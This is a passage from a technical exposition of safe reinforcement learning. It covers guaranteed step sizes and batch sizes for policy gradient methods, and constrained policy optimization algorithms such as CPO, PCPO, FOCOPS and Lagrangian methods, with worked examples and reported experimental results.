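Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta describe the same dilemma in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (2013) and measure it on a similar regulator task. With σ = 0.5, a constant step size α of 10⁻⁵ took 17,138 iterations, while 10⁻⁴ took 1,675. With σ = 1.25 or more, there was no iteration count for the larger step size, apparently because the policy diverged.

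An agent has no formula for J(θ), so a line search on the true return would have to run a new policy for every α it tried. Pirotta and colleagues rule this out because it would take too many policy evaluations. A line search is also a problem on a physical system, because the agent can find out how bad α = 0.003 is only by running the controller it produces. The agent could instead estimate the new policy's return from the old policy's data, but Papini and colleagues warn that this adds considerable variance. Both groups therefore choose α as conservative policy iteration does, by maximising a *guaranteed* gain that the agent can compute before the update.

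### The guaranteed gain

Suppose first that the agent knows the gradient exactly, and write ‖g‖ for its length. As the parameters start to move along the gradient, the return rises by ‖g‖ per unit of distance. This slope can change along the way. Let L be a limit on how fast, so that over a distance x the gradient changes by at most Lx. The slope at distance x is then at least ‖g‖ − Lx, and adding up the slopes from 0 to x gives a total rise of at least ‖g‖x − Lx²/2. An update covers the distance x = α‖g‖, so

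J(θ_new) − J(θ) ≥ α‖g‖² − α²L‖g‖²/2.

As in the earlier bounds, the second term penalizes the distance moved. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/L, where it is ‖g‖²/(2L). This is the smallest step size at which the slope could have fallen to zero. The guaranteed gain shrinks beyond this point and reaches zero at α = 2/L.

A finite L exists only if the return has no jumps or sharp corners as a function of the parameters. If the robot on the platform moved without randomness, a tiny change of the parameters could shift its path over the ledge, and the return would drop abruptly. A robot with noisy motor commands already falls now and then, and the same change only makes it fall somewhat more often. Papini and colleagues call a class of policies *smoothing* if its randomness guarantees a finite L in any environment with bounded rewards. They prove this for two common classes with fixed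 noise, Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of state features, and softmax policies, which turn a weighted sum for each action into probabilities.

For a smoothing policy,

L = R/(1−γ)² × [ 2γξ₁²/(1−γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃ ],

where R is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The other three constants measure how strongly the logarithm of the policy's probabilities reacts to the parameters, on average over actions and in the worst state. ξ₁ bounds the length of the first derivative, ξ₂ bounds its square, and ξ₃ bounds the size of the second derivative.

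When γ is close to 1, the first term dominates and L grows roughly as 1/(1−γ)³. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the values, which can be as large as R/(1−γ). Another comes from the number of steps the agent looks ahead, because changing the parameters alters its behaviour at each step. The last arises because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, which the same change also alters.

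For a Gaussian policy whose feature vector is never longer than M, the formula becomes

L = 2M²R / (σ²(1−γ)²) × [ 1 + 2γ/(3.14(1−γ)) ].

The table sets M, σ and R to 1.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| L | about 1,350 | about 1.3 million |
| Best guaranteed α = 1/L | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| L with the improved proof | 200 | 20,000 |
| Best guaranteed α with the improved proof | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

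If an agent looks ten times as far ahead, its steps must be almost a thousand times smaller. Even at γ = 0.9, the update shifts the mean action by only 0.0007 standard deviations if the gradient has length 1 and the policy has a single feature equal to 1. The guaranteed gain from this update is 0.0004, when returns range from −10 to 10. TRPO's usual radius of 0.01 would allow a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, about 190 times as far.

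The last two rows use a constant that Rui Yuan and colleagues derived in 2021, L = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1−γ)², which Papini and colleagues adopted for their experiments. It has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ) than the original constant. At γ = 0.99, it makes the guaranteed step 64 times as large for the same policy, rewards and environment. The original step was therefore small largely because of the proof rather than the task.

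### When the gradient is only an estimate

In practice the agent estimates the gradient from N trial runs, or *trajectories*. The simplest estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies each trajectory's total reward by a sum of derivatives that shows which parameter changes would have made the trajectory's actions more likely. GPOMDP refines this by crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it, which makes the estimate less noisy.

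Let ĝ be the estimate, and suppose that with probability at least 1−ω its error is no longer than β/√N. The constant β depends on the task, the estimator and ω. In the worst case the error lies exactly along ĝ, and the true slope in that direction is only ‖ĝ‖ − β/√N. The guaranteed gain is then

α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − β/√N) − α²L‖ĝ‖²/2,

which is largest at

α = (1/L) × (1 − β/(√N‖ĝ‖)).

If the possible error is a tenth as long as the estimated gradient ĝ, the agent takes nine tenths of the step it would take if it knew the gradient exactly. If the error could be as long as ĝ, the true gradient could be zero, and if the error could be longer, the return could fall in the direction of ĝ. In both cases, only a step size of α = 0 is guaranteed not to reduce the return.

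With a fixed batch size, an agent that reaches this point has to stop learning or collect more data. Because ĝ fluctuates, a single estimate with a small norm can bring the agent there by accident. Choosing a very large batch to prevent this wastes trials early on, when the gradient is large and easy to measure.

Papini and colleagues therefore choose α and N together, so as to maximise the guaranteed gain per trajectory. With the best α, the guaranteed gain of an update is (‖ĝ‖ − β/√N)²/(2L). Dividing by N and maximising gives

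α = 1/(2L) and N = 4β²/‖ĝ‖².

At this batch size, the error is at most half as long as the estimated gradient, and the guaranteed gain is ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). The learning rate is now constant, and the agent adapts the number of trials instead.

That number can be very large. By Chebyshev's inequality, β² is at most the variance of a single-trajectory estimate divided by ω. For GPOMDP with a Gaussian policy, this variance is at most M²R²/(σ²(1−γ)³), which is 1,000 when γ = 0.9 and the other constants are 1. With ω = 0.05, this bound gives β² = 20,000, so one update requires 80,000 trajectories when the gradient has length 1. If each trial took ten seconds, a robot would need more than nine days to collect them. The guaranteed gain from that update would be 0.0001 with the original L, or 0.0006 with the improved one. For REINFORCE, the variance bound grows with trajectory length, and the agent needs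 800,000 trajectories if each has 100 steps. The batch also grows as the policy approaches an optimum, because the gradient shrinks. At a gradient length of 0.1, GPOMDP needs 8 million trajectories.

In the 2022 journal version of their work, Papini and colleagues replaced Chebyshev's inequality with a bound whose failure probability falls exponentially as the permitted error grows. This increases the data needed for a single update, to about 43 million trajectories in the same one-parameter example. The new bound needs less data only over long runs. To keep the failure probability of a whole run at 0.05, the agent has to divide that probability among the updates. The batch size then grows in proportion to the number of updates with Chebyshev's inequality, but only logarithmically with the exponential bound. In this example, the exponential bound starts to require fewer trajectories after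 about 1,300 updates, when both bounds require more than 100 million per update.

### The Safe Policy Gradient algorithm

The formula for N contains a circle, because the right number of trajectories depends on the gradient that the agent is going to estimate from them. The *Safe Policy Gradient* algorithm (SPG) of Papini and colleagues gets around this by collecting the trajectories one at a time:

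1. Run the current policy once more and recompute ĝ from all trajectories gathered for this update.
2. Calculate how long the error may be after i trajectories, allowing a failure probability of ω/(i(i+1)).
3. If the error may be more than half as long as ĝ, return to step 1.
4. Otherwise update the parameters with α = 1/(2L), discard the data and begin the next update.

The allowance in step 2 shrinks because the agent checks after every trajectory, and each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample. The allowances for all the checks add up to ω, so the guarantee holds for the update as a whole. Papini and colleagues prove that the expected number of trajectories collected is finite unless the true gradient is zero. Their bound on that number is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so it is high for large networks.

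Two earlier algorithms led up to SPG. Pirotta and colleagues derived the first guaranteed step for Gaussian policies in 2013, with a penalty that grows with the volume of the action space. A Gaussian policy's action space is unbounded, so the designer has to limit it. Papini and colleagues also point out that the theorem covers a step along the true gradient, whereas the algorithm can only step along an estimate. The 2017 paper kept the 2013 bound and added the adaptive batch. Its algorithm changes only the parameter with the largest estimated gradient component at each update, because that choice maximises the bound.

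The 2017 experiments show why the batch size matters as much as the step size. Papini and colleagues ran the position controller with fixed settings and counted the updates that improved it. The table gives the shares of updates that did so for σ = 0.5.

| Learning rate α | 10,000 trajectories | 1,000 trajectories | 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 96% | 53% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 73% | 51% |
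| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 82% | 56% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 84% | 58% |

With 100 trajectories per update, making the step a thousand times smaller raised the share of improvements only from 50 to 58 per cent. The estimated direction was mostly noise, and a short step in a random direction is about as likely to lower the return as to raise it. The shares also depend on how far a run has progressed, because a policy that has reached its optimum can only get worse. With σ = 1 and α = 10⁻³, the share was lower for the largest batch (24 per cent) than for the smallest (50 per cent).

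The journal version tests SPG on two simulated tasks. The first again uses a one-parameter controller, with trajectories of 10 steps, γ = 0.9, the improved L of about 200 and a failure probability of 0.05 for the whole run. Its expected return can be calculated exactly, without sampling noise that could mask a decline. Both SPG and the 2017 algorithm improved monotonically in all five runs. SPG learned faster, mostly because its step was more than 100 times as large in most updates. With its step doubled to 1/L, SPG reached a good policy sooner, but the original setting did better in the long run.

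On the second task, balancing a pole on a cart, Papini and colleagues relaxed the requirement by letting the return fall, provided it stayed at or above a set fraction of the best return so far. If the designer tolerates a loss of up to Δ per update and the agent uses α = 1/L, the agent can stop collecting data once the possible error is at most ‖ĝ‖/2 + LΔ/‖ĝ‖. With L = 200, a gradient of length 1 and a tolerated loss of 0.01, the permitted error rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the agent needs about a twenty-fifth of the data. A related version requires the return to be at least a fraction of a fixed baseline policy's return.

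In SPG's pole-balancing runs, the return stayed above its threshold, and looser thresholds gave faster learning. Ordinary GPOMDP has no safety guarantee, but with the same small step and a fixed batch of 100 trajectories, its performance did not oscillate noticeably either. Papini and colleagues take this as a sign that their settings are still too conservative. On this task, SPG's adaptive batch provided a guarantee but required considerably more trials, and it did not prevent any failure that the small step alone would have allowed.

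### Why one constant fits so badly

Much of the excess caution comes from using a single L for every value of the parameters. Near the position controller's best parameter, the return has a curvature of about 30, so with an exact gradient, a step size of about 1/30 would be close to ideal. The paper's limits on s and a give M = 2 and R = 4. With σ = 1, the improved L is 3,200, which makes the guaranteed step size about a hundred times smaller than it needs to be there.

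At other parameter values, however, the caution is justified. In the version without limits, the curvature at θ = 0 is about 34,500, more than a thousand times that at the optimum. It grows further as θ approaches the values at which the controller becomes unstable, so no finite L bounds it everywhere. The limits keep the rewards bounded and make a finite L possible, but L must still allow for the highest curvature anywhere. A local value of L would permit larger steps in the flat regions, but to use one safely, the agent would have to know the curvature along the whole step before taking it.

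Reducing exploration noise towards the end of training slows guaranteed progress, because L and the variance bound that sets the batch size are both proportional to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the guaranteed step becomes a hundred times smaller and the batch a hundred times larger, growing from 80,000 trajectories to 8 million for the same gradient length. Yet reducing the noise is often the most useful thing a learner can do. The best position controller loses 13.2 units, about 12 of them because of its own random pushes, and with σ = 0.1 it would lose only 1.2 in total. For a robot beside a ledge, the noise is itself dangerous. The guarantees therefore allow the slowest progress for the low-noise policies that are most desirable at the end of training. Softmax policies have the same difficulty, because their temperature, which sets how random they are, enters L in the same way as σ.

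For neural networks the constants are usually unknown. When a network computes the mean of a Gaussian policy, ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ depend on the first and second derivatives of its output with respect to every weight, and the bounds have to hold in all states and for all permitted weights. In a network with several layers, the effect of one weight is multiplied by the weights in later layers, so no such bound exists unless the designer limits the size of the weights. Papini and colleagues suggest activation functions with bounded derivatives, such as tanh, and leave the rest to future work. Their proofs and experiments cover only policies with fixed features, trained by methods that estimate the gradient directly from trajectories. Many practical algorithms use a learned value function to reduce the noise, and errors in that function bias the gradient, which more trajectories do not correct.

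### Doing without the guaranteed constants

A practitioner may reply that this precision is unnecessary because steps far above 1/L often work and the agent can estimate any constants it needs from experience.

A theoretical result supports the first half of this reply. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) studies tabular softmax policies, in which every state-action pair has its own parameter. It proves that policy gradient with exact gradients converges to an optimal policy for *any* constant α, provided the starting distribution covers every state. Earlier convergence proofs required α to be at most 1/L.

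The performance-difference identity shows why a large step does no harm in this case. Let x be an action's old probability times its advantage. These values sum to zero in each state. An exact gradient step multiplies each action's weight by e^(cx), where c is positive and proportional to α. The new policy's expected advantage in the state is then proportional to the sum of x × e^(cx) over the actions. The factor e^(cx) enlarges positive x and shrinks negative x towards zero, so the sum cannot be negative. If this holds in every state, the return cannot fall, however large α is.

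The argument fails once states share parameters. In the position controller, a single θ sets the push at every position, so a large step makes all the pushes too strong at once. The argument also depends on exact advantages. If the agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, a large α makes that action almost certain in a single update. The result of Liu and colleagues shows that 1/L is a sufficient but not a necessary limit, and that the danger of a large step depends heavily on shared parameters and estimation errors. It therefore does not show that large steps are safe on a robot.

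Another way to avoid the constants is to learn the step size from other tasks. In *Meta Learning the Step Size in Policy Gradient Methods*, Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli (2021) trained a reinforcement learning algorithm to recommend a step size for each policy and task. They report advantages across a range of environments. Unlike a worst-case constant, the recommended step size can adapt to the local curvature. But the method depends on the new task resembling the old ones, and it does not bound the loss from any single update.

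The 2017 experiments by Papini and colleagues compare estimated constants with guaranteed ones. Some of their error bounds require the range of the gradient estimates, which is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. The rigorous version derives this range from the worst case, while the practical version uses the largest and smallest values the agent has seen so far. Using the estimated range instead of the worst-case one raised average performance by 2.1 with Hoeffding's bound and by 0.6 with Bernstein's, which is tighter.

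These runs used a failure probability of 0.95, so even the rigorous version had a very weak guarantee. Fast learning also raises the average performance over a run, and that average does not count the updates that made the policy worse. With Chebyshev's inequality, raising the permitted failure probability from 0.05 to 0.95 improved the average by 1.2. The comparison is good evidence that estimated constants save trials, but weak evidence about whether they keep a policy safe.

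The error bound may not hold when accidents are rare. A robot that has never fallen has no large negative reward in its data, so its estimated range and its batches are both too small. The bound is therefore least reliable just before the first fall.

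## Constrained policy optimization: updates that must respect a cost limit

The guarantees described so far protect the return, so they prevent falls only to the extent that the reward penalizes them. On the platform with two routes, the long one earns 6 without falls, and the short one earns 10 with 3 falls in 100 crossings. Suppose a robot starts on the long route and takes the short one slightly more often after each update. Its return rises steadily from 6 towards 10, as monotonic improvement requires. But if the limit is 1 fall in 100 crossings, the robot reaches it when it takes the short route a third of the time, and each later update puts it further over the limit.

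With a penalty of 200 per fall, the best policy always takes the long route, but an update that gains 3 in progress and adds one fall per 100 crossings still counts as an improvement because it loses only 2 in penalties. Achiam (2021) argues in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem with fixed penalties, because even if the best policy under a penalty avoids every hazard, the policies used during training may not. Achiam also argues that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions.

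CPO, the algorithm from Achiam and colleagues' *Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore keeps cost and reward separate and applies the cost limit at every update.

### A bound on the change in cost

Mathematically, a cost is a second reward that the agent tries to keep low. The robot can estimate a cost advantage, A_C(s,a), which is how much more cost it should expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its policy. The performance-difference identity holds for costs too, and the surrogate for the new policy's cost again uses the old visit counts:

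L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + Σₛ ρ_π(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_C(s,a).

Achiam and colleagues bound the error of this surrogate. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Let ε be the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. Then

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + [2γε/(1−γ)²] × D.

The surrogate is wrong only because the visit counts change, and each misplaced visit adds an error of at most ε. The rest of the proof limits the number of misplaced visits. At each of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the new policy chooses differently from the old one with an average probability of D. One different choice can put the robot in different states for about the next 1/(1−γ) steps. The factor of 2 arises because each misplaced visit counts twice, once in the state that loses it and once in the state that gains it.

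By Pinsker's inequality, D is at most √(K/2), where K is the average KL divergence.

In the two-state example from the discussion of mixing, suppose each step along the edge costs 0.1, for the risk of slipping, and everything else costs nothing. The old policy stays in the middle, so its cost is zero. At each step, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α, and the candidate moves to the edge and stays there. The surrogate predicts a cost of zero for every α, because the old policy never visits the edge. The true cost is 0.9α², and the bound is 18α². With a limit of 0.1, the robot could safely use any α up to 0.33, but the bound permits only values up to 0.07. The surrogate alone would permit any α up to 1, where the true cost is nine times the limit.

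### The guaranteed update and why its authors dropped it

The bound leads directly to an update that is safe in theory. The agent chooses the policy that solves

maximise L(π′) − B_R √K subject to L_C(π′) + B_C √K ≤ d.

B_R and B_C are large enough to cover the worst-case errors in the return and the cost, respectively. For the cost, B_C = √2 γε/(1−γ)². If the first policy respects the limit, each update can keep the current policy, as in the theory behind TRPO, so the return never falls and every later policy also respects the limit.

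This argument requires exact advantages and an upper limit on ε that holds for any policy the agent might choose, including in states it has never visited. Achiam and colleagues give a different reason for not using the update. When the discount factor is close to 1, the penalties are so steep that the steps would be too small.

With γ = 0.99, B_C is about 14,000 × ε. Suppose the designer has to allow for ε = 0.1 and the current policy's cost is 5 below the limit. An update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged can then have an average divergence of at most about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual trust-region radius of 0.01. The permitted step also shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, which slows progress towards the best feasible policy, since that policy usually lies at the limit when safety and reward conflict.

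### The trust-region version and its worst case

CPO drops both penalties and limits the divergence directly:

maximise L(π′) subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d and K ≤ δ.

This is TRPO's problem with an added limit on the surrogate cost. The limit uses a surrogate because the agent cannot calculate the true cost of a policy it has not yet run. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region but has the same difficulty. Its exact update would never violate the limit if the first policy were safe, but computing that update requires the cost of the policy the update is meant to find.

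Without the safety margin B_C √K, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of CPO's problem satisfies

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)².

The second term, the worst-case violation, has the same form as the bound on how much return a TRPO update can lose. The table gives this violation at δ = 0.01 for a cost of at most 1 per step. The last row gives the ε at which the worst-case violation alone equals the highest possible total cost, so the bound no longer rules out any total cost.

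| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case violation | 13ε | 1,400ε | 5,600ε |
| Highest possible discounted cost | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Bound uninformative once ε exceeds | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.036 |

These values of ε are easy to exceed. Suppose that in a single state, the new policy is 10 percentage points more likely than the old one to step into an unsafe area for one step. That alone makes ε about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the worst-case violation is then 140, more than the robot could incur by being unsafe at every step. Shrinking the trust region reduces this violation slowly, because the violation is proportional to √δ. Reducing it to 1 in this example would require making δ about 20,000 times smaller.

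The bound is more useful than one would think from these numbers because it starts from the limit d, not from the previous policy's cost, so the errors of successive updates do not add up. But this holds only while CPO's problem has a solution. Once a policy has exceeded the limit, the trust region around it may contain no policy whose surrogate cost is low enough, and the theorem then does not apply to the next update. CPO also inherits TRPO's bound on how much return an update can lose, but the proof requires the current policy to be within the limit. If it is above the limit, CPO may have to give up more return than the bound allows to get back under it.

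### How CPO computes an update

CPO approximates this problem in the same way as TRPO. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the return, b the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C(π) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy is safe. With F again measuring how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to the parameters, the problem becomes

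maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ.

The return and the cost are now linear in x, and the divergence is quadratic. With two parameters, the trust region is an ellipse around the current policy, and the cost limit is a straight line with the permitted policies on one side. CPO looks for the point farthest in the direction of g that is inside the ellipse and on the permitted side of the line.

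Suppose F is the identity matrix, δ = 0.005, g = (100, 0) and b = (30, 40). The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.1, within which the predicted cost can rise or fall by at most 5. CPO's update depends on how far the current policy's cost is from the limit.

| Current cost relative to limit | Policies in the trust region predicted to respect the limit | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost | ν |
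|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below | All | +10 | +3 | 0 |
| 1 below | Some | +9.0 | +1 | 0.87 |
| 3 above | Some | +2.8 | −3 | 2.4 |
| 7 above | None | −6 | −5 | not used |

In the first row, the limit makes no difference and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step. In the second, that step would overshoot the limit by 2, so CPO changes the step's direction, which reduces the predicted gain by about a tenth. In the third, the current policy already exceeds the limit, but CPO can bring it back to the limit in one update and still gain some return. In the fourth, CPO needs a separate procedure, the recovery step.

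**The dual problem.** To find the steps in the second and third rows, CPO solves an equivalent problem with far fewer unknowns, the *dual*. It has one unknown, λ, for the trust region and one, ν, for each cost limit. The step is then

x = (1/λ) F⁻¹ (g − νb).

ν is the Lagrange multiplier, or penalty per unit of cost, and λ scales the step to fit inside the trust region. With a single limit, both have closed-form solutions, so CPO needs no further search. Unlike the basic Lagrangian methods, CPO calculates ν from scratch at each update. In the example, ν rises from 0.87 to 2.4 as soon as the policy exceeds its limit.

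CPO's linear and quadratic approximations are accurate only for small steps, so it uses a line search to check the proposed step against the surrogates and the measured divergence, and shortens the step if necessary. The implementation in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library, tries the full step first and multiplies it by 0.8 after each failure, up to 20 times. To pass, a step must keep the average divergence within δ. If the policy is below its cost limit, the surrogate cost may rise by no more than the remaining room, and the surrogate return must not fall. If the policy is above its limit, the surrogate cost must not rise, but the return may fall. If no step passes, the policy stays as it is.

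As in TRPO, these checks use the old policy's data, so they cannot catch an error in the surrogates themselves.

**The recovery step.** If no policy in the trust region is predicted to respect the limit, CPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the region allows. *ACPO* (2023), an algorithm that applies the same approach to average reward and cost per step, contains a short derivation. Minimising c + bᵀx subject to ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ means moving in the direction −F⁻¹b up to the boundary of the region:

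x = −√(2δ/(bᵀF⁻¹b)) F⁻¹b.

Achiam and colleagues justify this direction by considering what happens as the permitted part of the trust region shrinks. In the example, when the policy is exactly 5 above its limit, only one point of the circle is still permitted, and the recovery step moves the policy to that point. CPO therefore changes smoothly from ordinary updates to recovery.

Recovery can take several updates. In the fourth row, the policy's cost is still 2 above its limit after the step, and the robot has to run this unsafe policy to collect data for the next update. The return is also predicted to fall by 6. ACPO includes the reward gradient in its recovery rule, so it still takes some account of reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which limits a high percentile of the cost instead of its mean, first restores the limit on the mean and then the stricter limit on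 the high percentile. Like CPO's, its worst-case bound on the size of a violation covers only the ordinary update.

### Adding a safety margin

In the second and third rows of the example, the predicted cost after the update equals the limit. That is the best choice if the prediction is correct. But if the true cost is as likely to be above the prediction as below it, about half of these updates will violate the limit, even if only slightly.

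To reduce this risk, Achiam and colleagues replace the cost C with a higher one, C⁺ = C + Δ, and apply the same limit to it. In most of their tasks, Δ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a neural network that learns during training. A robot heading for the ledge then incurs a cost before it gets there. This provides a margin and gives the algorithm a smoother signal than rare, sudden costs.

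The size of the margin does not come from the worst-case bound, so the theorem does not guarantee that the margin is large enough. The network also has to learn from the robot's own visits to unsafe states, so if the robot has never been near the ledge, the network may predict almost no danger there.

Estimation errors can also affect the cost gradient b. CPO estimates advantages with learned value functions, and a setting determines how much weight distant costs receive. In the ant and humanoid tasks described below, Achiam and colleagues found that without extra discounting of distant costs, the estimated cost gradient was much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The example suggests why, since if the true gradient were only half as large as the estimate, the step in the third row would lower the cost by 1.5 instead of 3, and the policy would remain above its limit. Achiam and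 colleagues solved the problem by comparing three values of the setting. On a physical robot, such a search would itself involve unsafe trials.

### The original locomotion experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In *Circle*, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip much narrower than the circle. The strip has no physical walls, so only the cost discourages the agent from leaving. In *Gather*, the agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on Circle.

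| Task | Cost limit | Steps per trial | Runs | Cost in the main published curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 5 | C⁺ |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 10 | C⁺ |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | C⁺ |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 5 | C |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 10 | C⁺ |

The policies were neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience, with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. At this discount factor, the worst-case bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.036, so a good result here would be evidence about typical behaviour rather than a consequence of the theorem.

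The main comparison was with *primal-dual optimization* (PDO), a Lagrangian method that updates its multiplier by the rule

ν_new = max(0, ν + 0.01 × (J_C(π) − d)).

PDO used the same trust-region steps as CPO, so the comparison mainly tests how each method sets ν. To check that the limits mattered, Achiam and colleagues also ran ordinary TRPO, which ignores the cost, and found that its policies earned their reward by exceeding the limits.

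CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks. PDO usually ended with a policy within the limit, but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed approximately within the limit until the ant learned to run, around update 350, and then rose sharply because the multiplier could not grow fast enough. Starting with ν = 1,000 instead of 0 kept PDO within the limit in the point-mass tasks, but could greatly reduce the return.

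Fixed penalties were even harder to set. In Ant-Circle, TRPO with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost produced policies with very high costs. With a penalty of 5, the ant avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have had to find a value between these by trial and error, whereas CPO calculated the penalty itself.

Achiam and colleagues report CPO's costs as curves averaged over 5 or 10 runs. They do not report how many policies exceeded the limit or the largest excess. Half the runs could be above the limit even when the average is exactly at it.

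However, four of the five main curves show C⁺, which is never lower than the true cost, so the true cost may have been within the limit even where a curve was slightly above it. A separate test on the two ant tasks measured the true cost directly. CPO came close to respecting the limit without the added margin, and the margin corrected almost all of the remaining error. This suggests that the approximations caused little error in these tasks, but the designer had to add a correction outside the theorem to compensate for it.

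Achiam repeats these experiments in a 2021 thesis and interprets them more cautiously, writing that the results suggest an advantage for CPO over PDO but "the story is complicated and merits further analysis". On a harder set of tasks in the thesis, CPO failed to enforce its limit in nearly every case, which Achiam attributes to errors in the surrogate cost.

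## Later constrained updates and their measured violations

CPO's recovery step ignores the reward, and each update requires calculations with the matrix F, which are computationally heavy for a large network. The first successors changed these two parts. Later ones changed what the cost limit applies to, and a competing family of methods replaced the limit with a penalty on cost.

### Projection and cheaper updates

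*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost. If the new policy's surrogate cost is above the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. It needs no separate recovery step because this projection works from both safe and unsafe policies.

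In the earlier example with a circular trust region, when the policy's cost is 7 above its limit, CPO's recovery step lowers the cost by 5 and the return by 6. PCPO lowers the cost by 7 and the return by only 2. However, PCPO's combined step has a length of 0.16, which exceeds the trust region's radius of 0.1, so the predictions it relies on are less reliable.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that includes this effect. From a policy within the limit, PCPO's worst-case violation is the same as CPO's. From a policy that exceeds the limit by c, it is

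√(2δ + c²/(bᵀF⁻¹b)) × γε/(1−γ)²,

which in the example is 1.7 times as large. PCPO's bound therefore also covers recovery, which CPO's theorem leaves out, although it is just as loose.

Yang and colleagues report that PCPO violated constraints less than a third as much as earlier methods and earned about 15 per cent more reward on two of Achiam and colleagues' robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks. The gain in reward has not carried over to other tasks. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested PCPO and Achiam and colleagues' CPO on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. PCPO's return was 1,729, compared with 3,056 for CPO, and both kept their costs below the limit.

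PCPO still needs the matrix F. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), which Yiming Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, avoids it by leaving the network aside at first. If the agent could choose the probabilities in every state freely, the best new policy would be proportional to

π(a|s) × exp([A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)]/λ),

where ν is the price of cost and λ controls the size of the change. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. With ν = 3 and λ = 2, its weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, even though the action would raise the return. Ordinary gradient steps then bring the network close to this target. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, describe the underlying problem as almost the same as CPO's. Unlike CPO, FOCOPS adjusts ν gradually over many updates.

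Two algorithms from 2022 also split each update into two steps. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) takes a reward step and then a projection, like PCPO, but its new performance bounds cover generalized advantage estimation, a noise-reducing method that most implementations use but CPO's theorem leaves out. Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) first solves a convex problem for the best action probabilities under the cost limit, then trains the network to match them. It can reuse data from earlier policies, which CPO discards after each update.

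### Putting a price on cost

Lagrangian methods penalise cost in the objective instead of enforcing the cost limit within each update. The agent maximises J(π) − νJ_C(π) with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or TRPO. After each batch of trials, it adjusts the multiplier ν, the weight on cost, by the same kind of rule as PDO. Lagrangian methods became the main alternative to CPO because they take little computation and work with almost any learning algorithm.

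The weakness is that ν adjusts late, because it depends on past violations as well as the current one. Suppose that the right value of ν is 2, that the cost changes by 2 − ν at each update, and that ν rises by 0.05 per unit of excess cost. The policy has just reached its limit and ν is still zero. The cost rises for seven updates, to 9 above the limit, by which time ν is close to 2. Because the cost is still above the limit, ν keeps rising, and it reaches 4, twice the right value, when the cost returns to the limit after 14 updates. The policy then becomes far too cautious, its cost falls to 9 below the limit, and ν drops back towards zero, after which the cycle repeats.

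In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed the PID Lagrangian method, a remedy from control engineering. It adds two terms to the Lagrange multiplier, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is rising. In the example, adding 0.3 per unit of current excess is enough to halve the peak excess to 4.4. The cost then settles at the limit without swinging far below it.

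Even this version has to violate the limit before ν reaches the right value. If the lasting part of ν starts at zero and rises by 0.05 per unit of excess, it can reach 2 only after a total excess of 40. A higher learning rate reduces that total but makes ν less stable. Starting ν high can avoid the violations altogether, but it also limits the reward, as Achiam and colleagues found when they started ν at 1,000.

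### The Safety Gym benchmark

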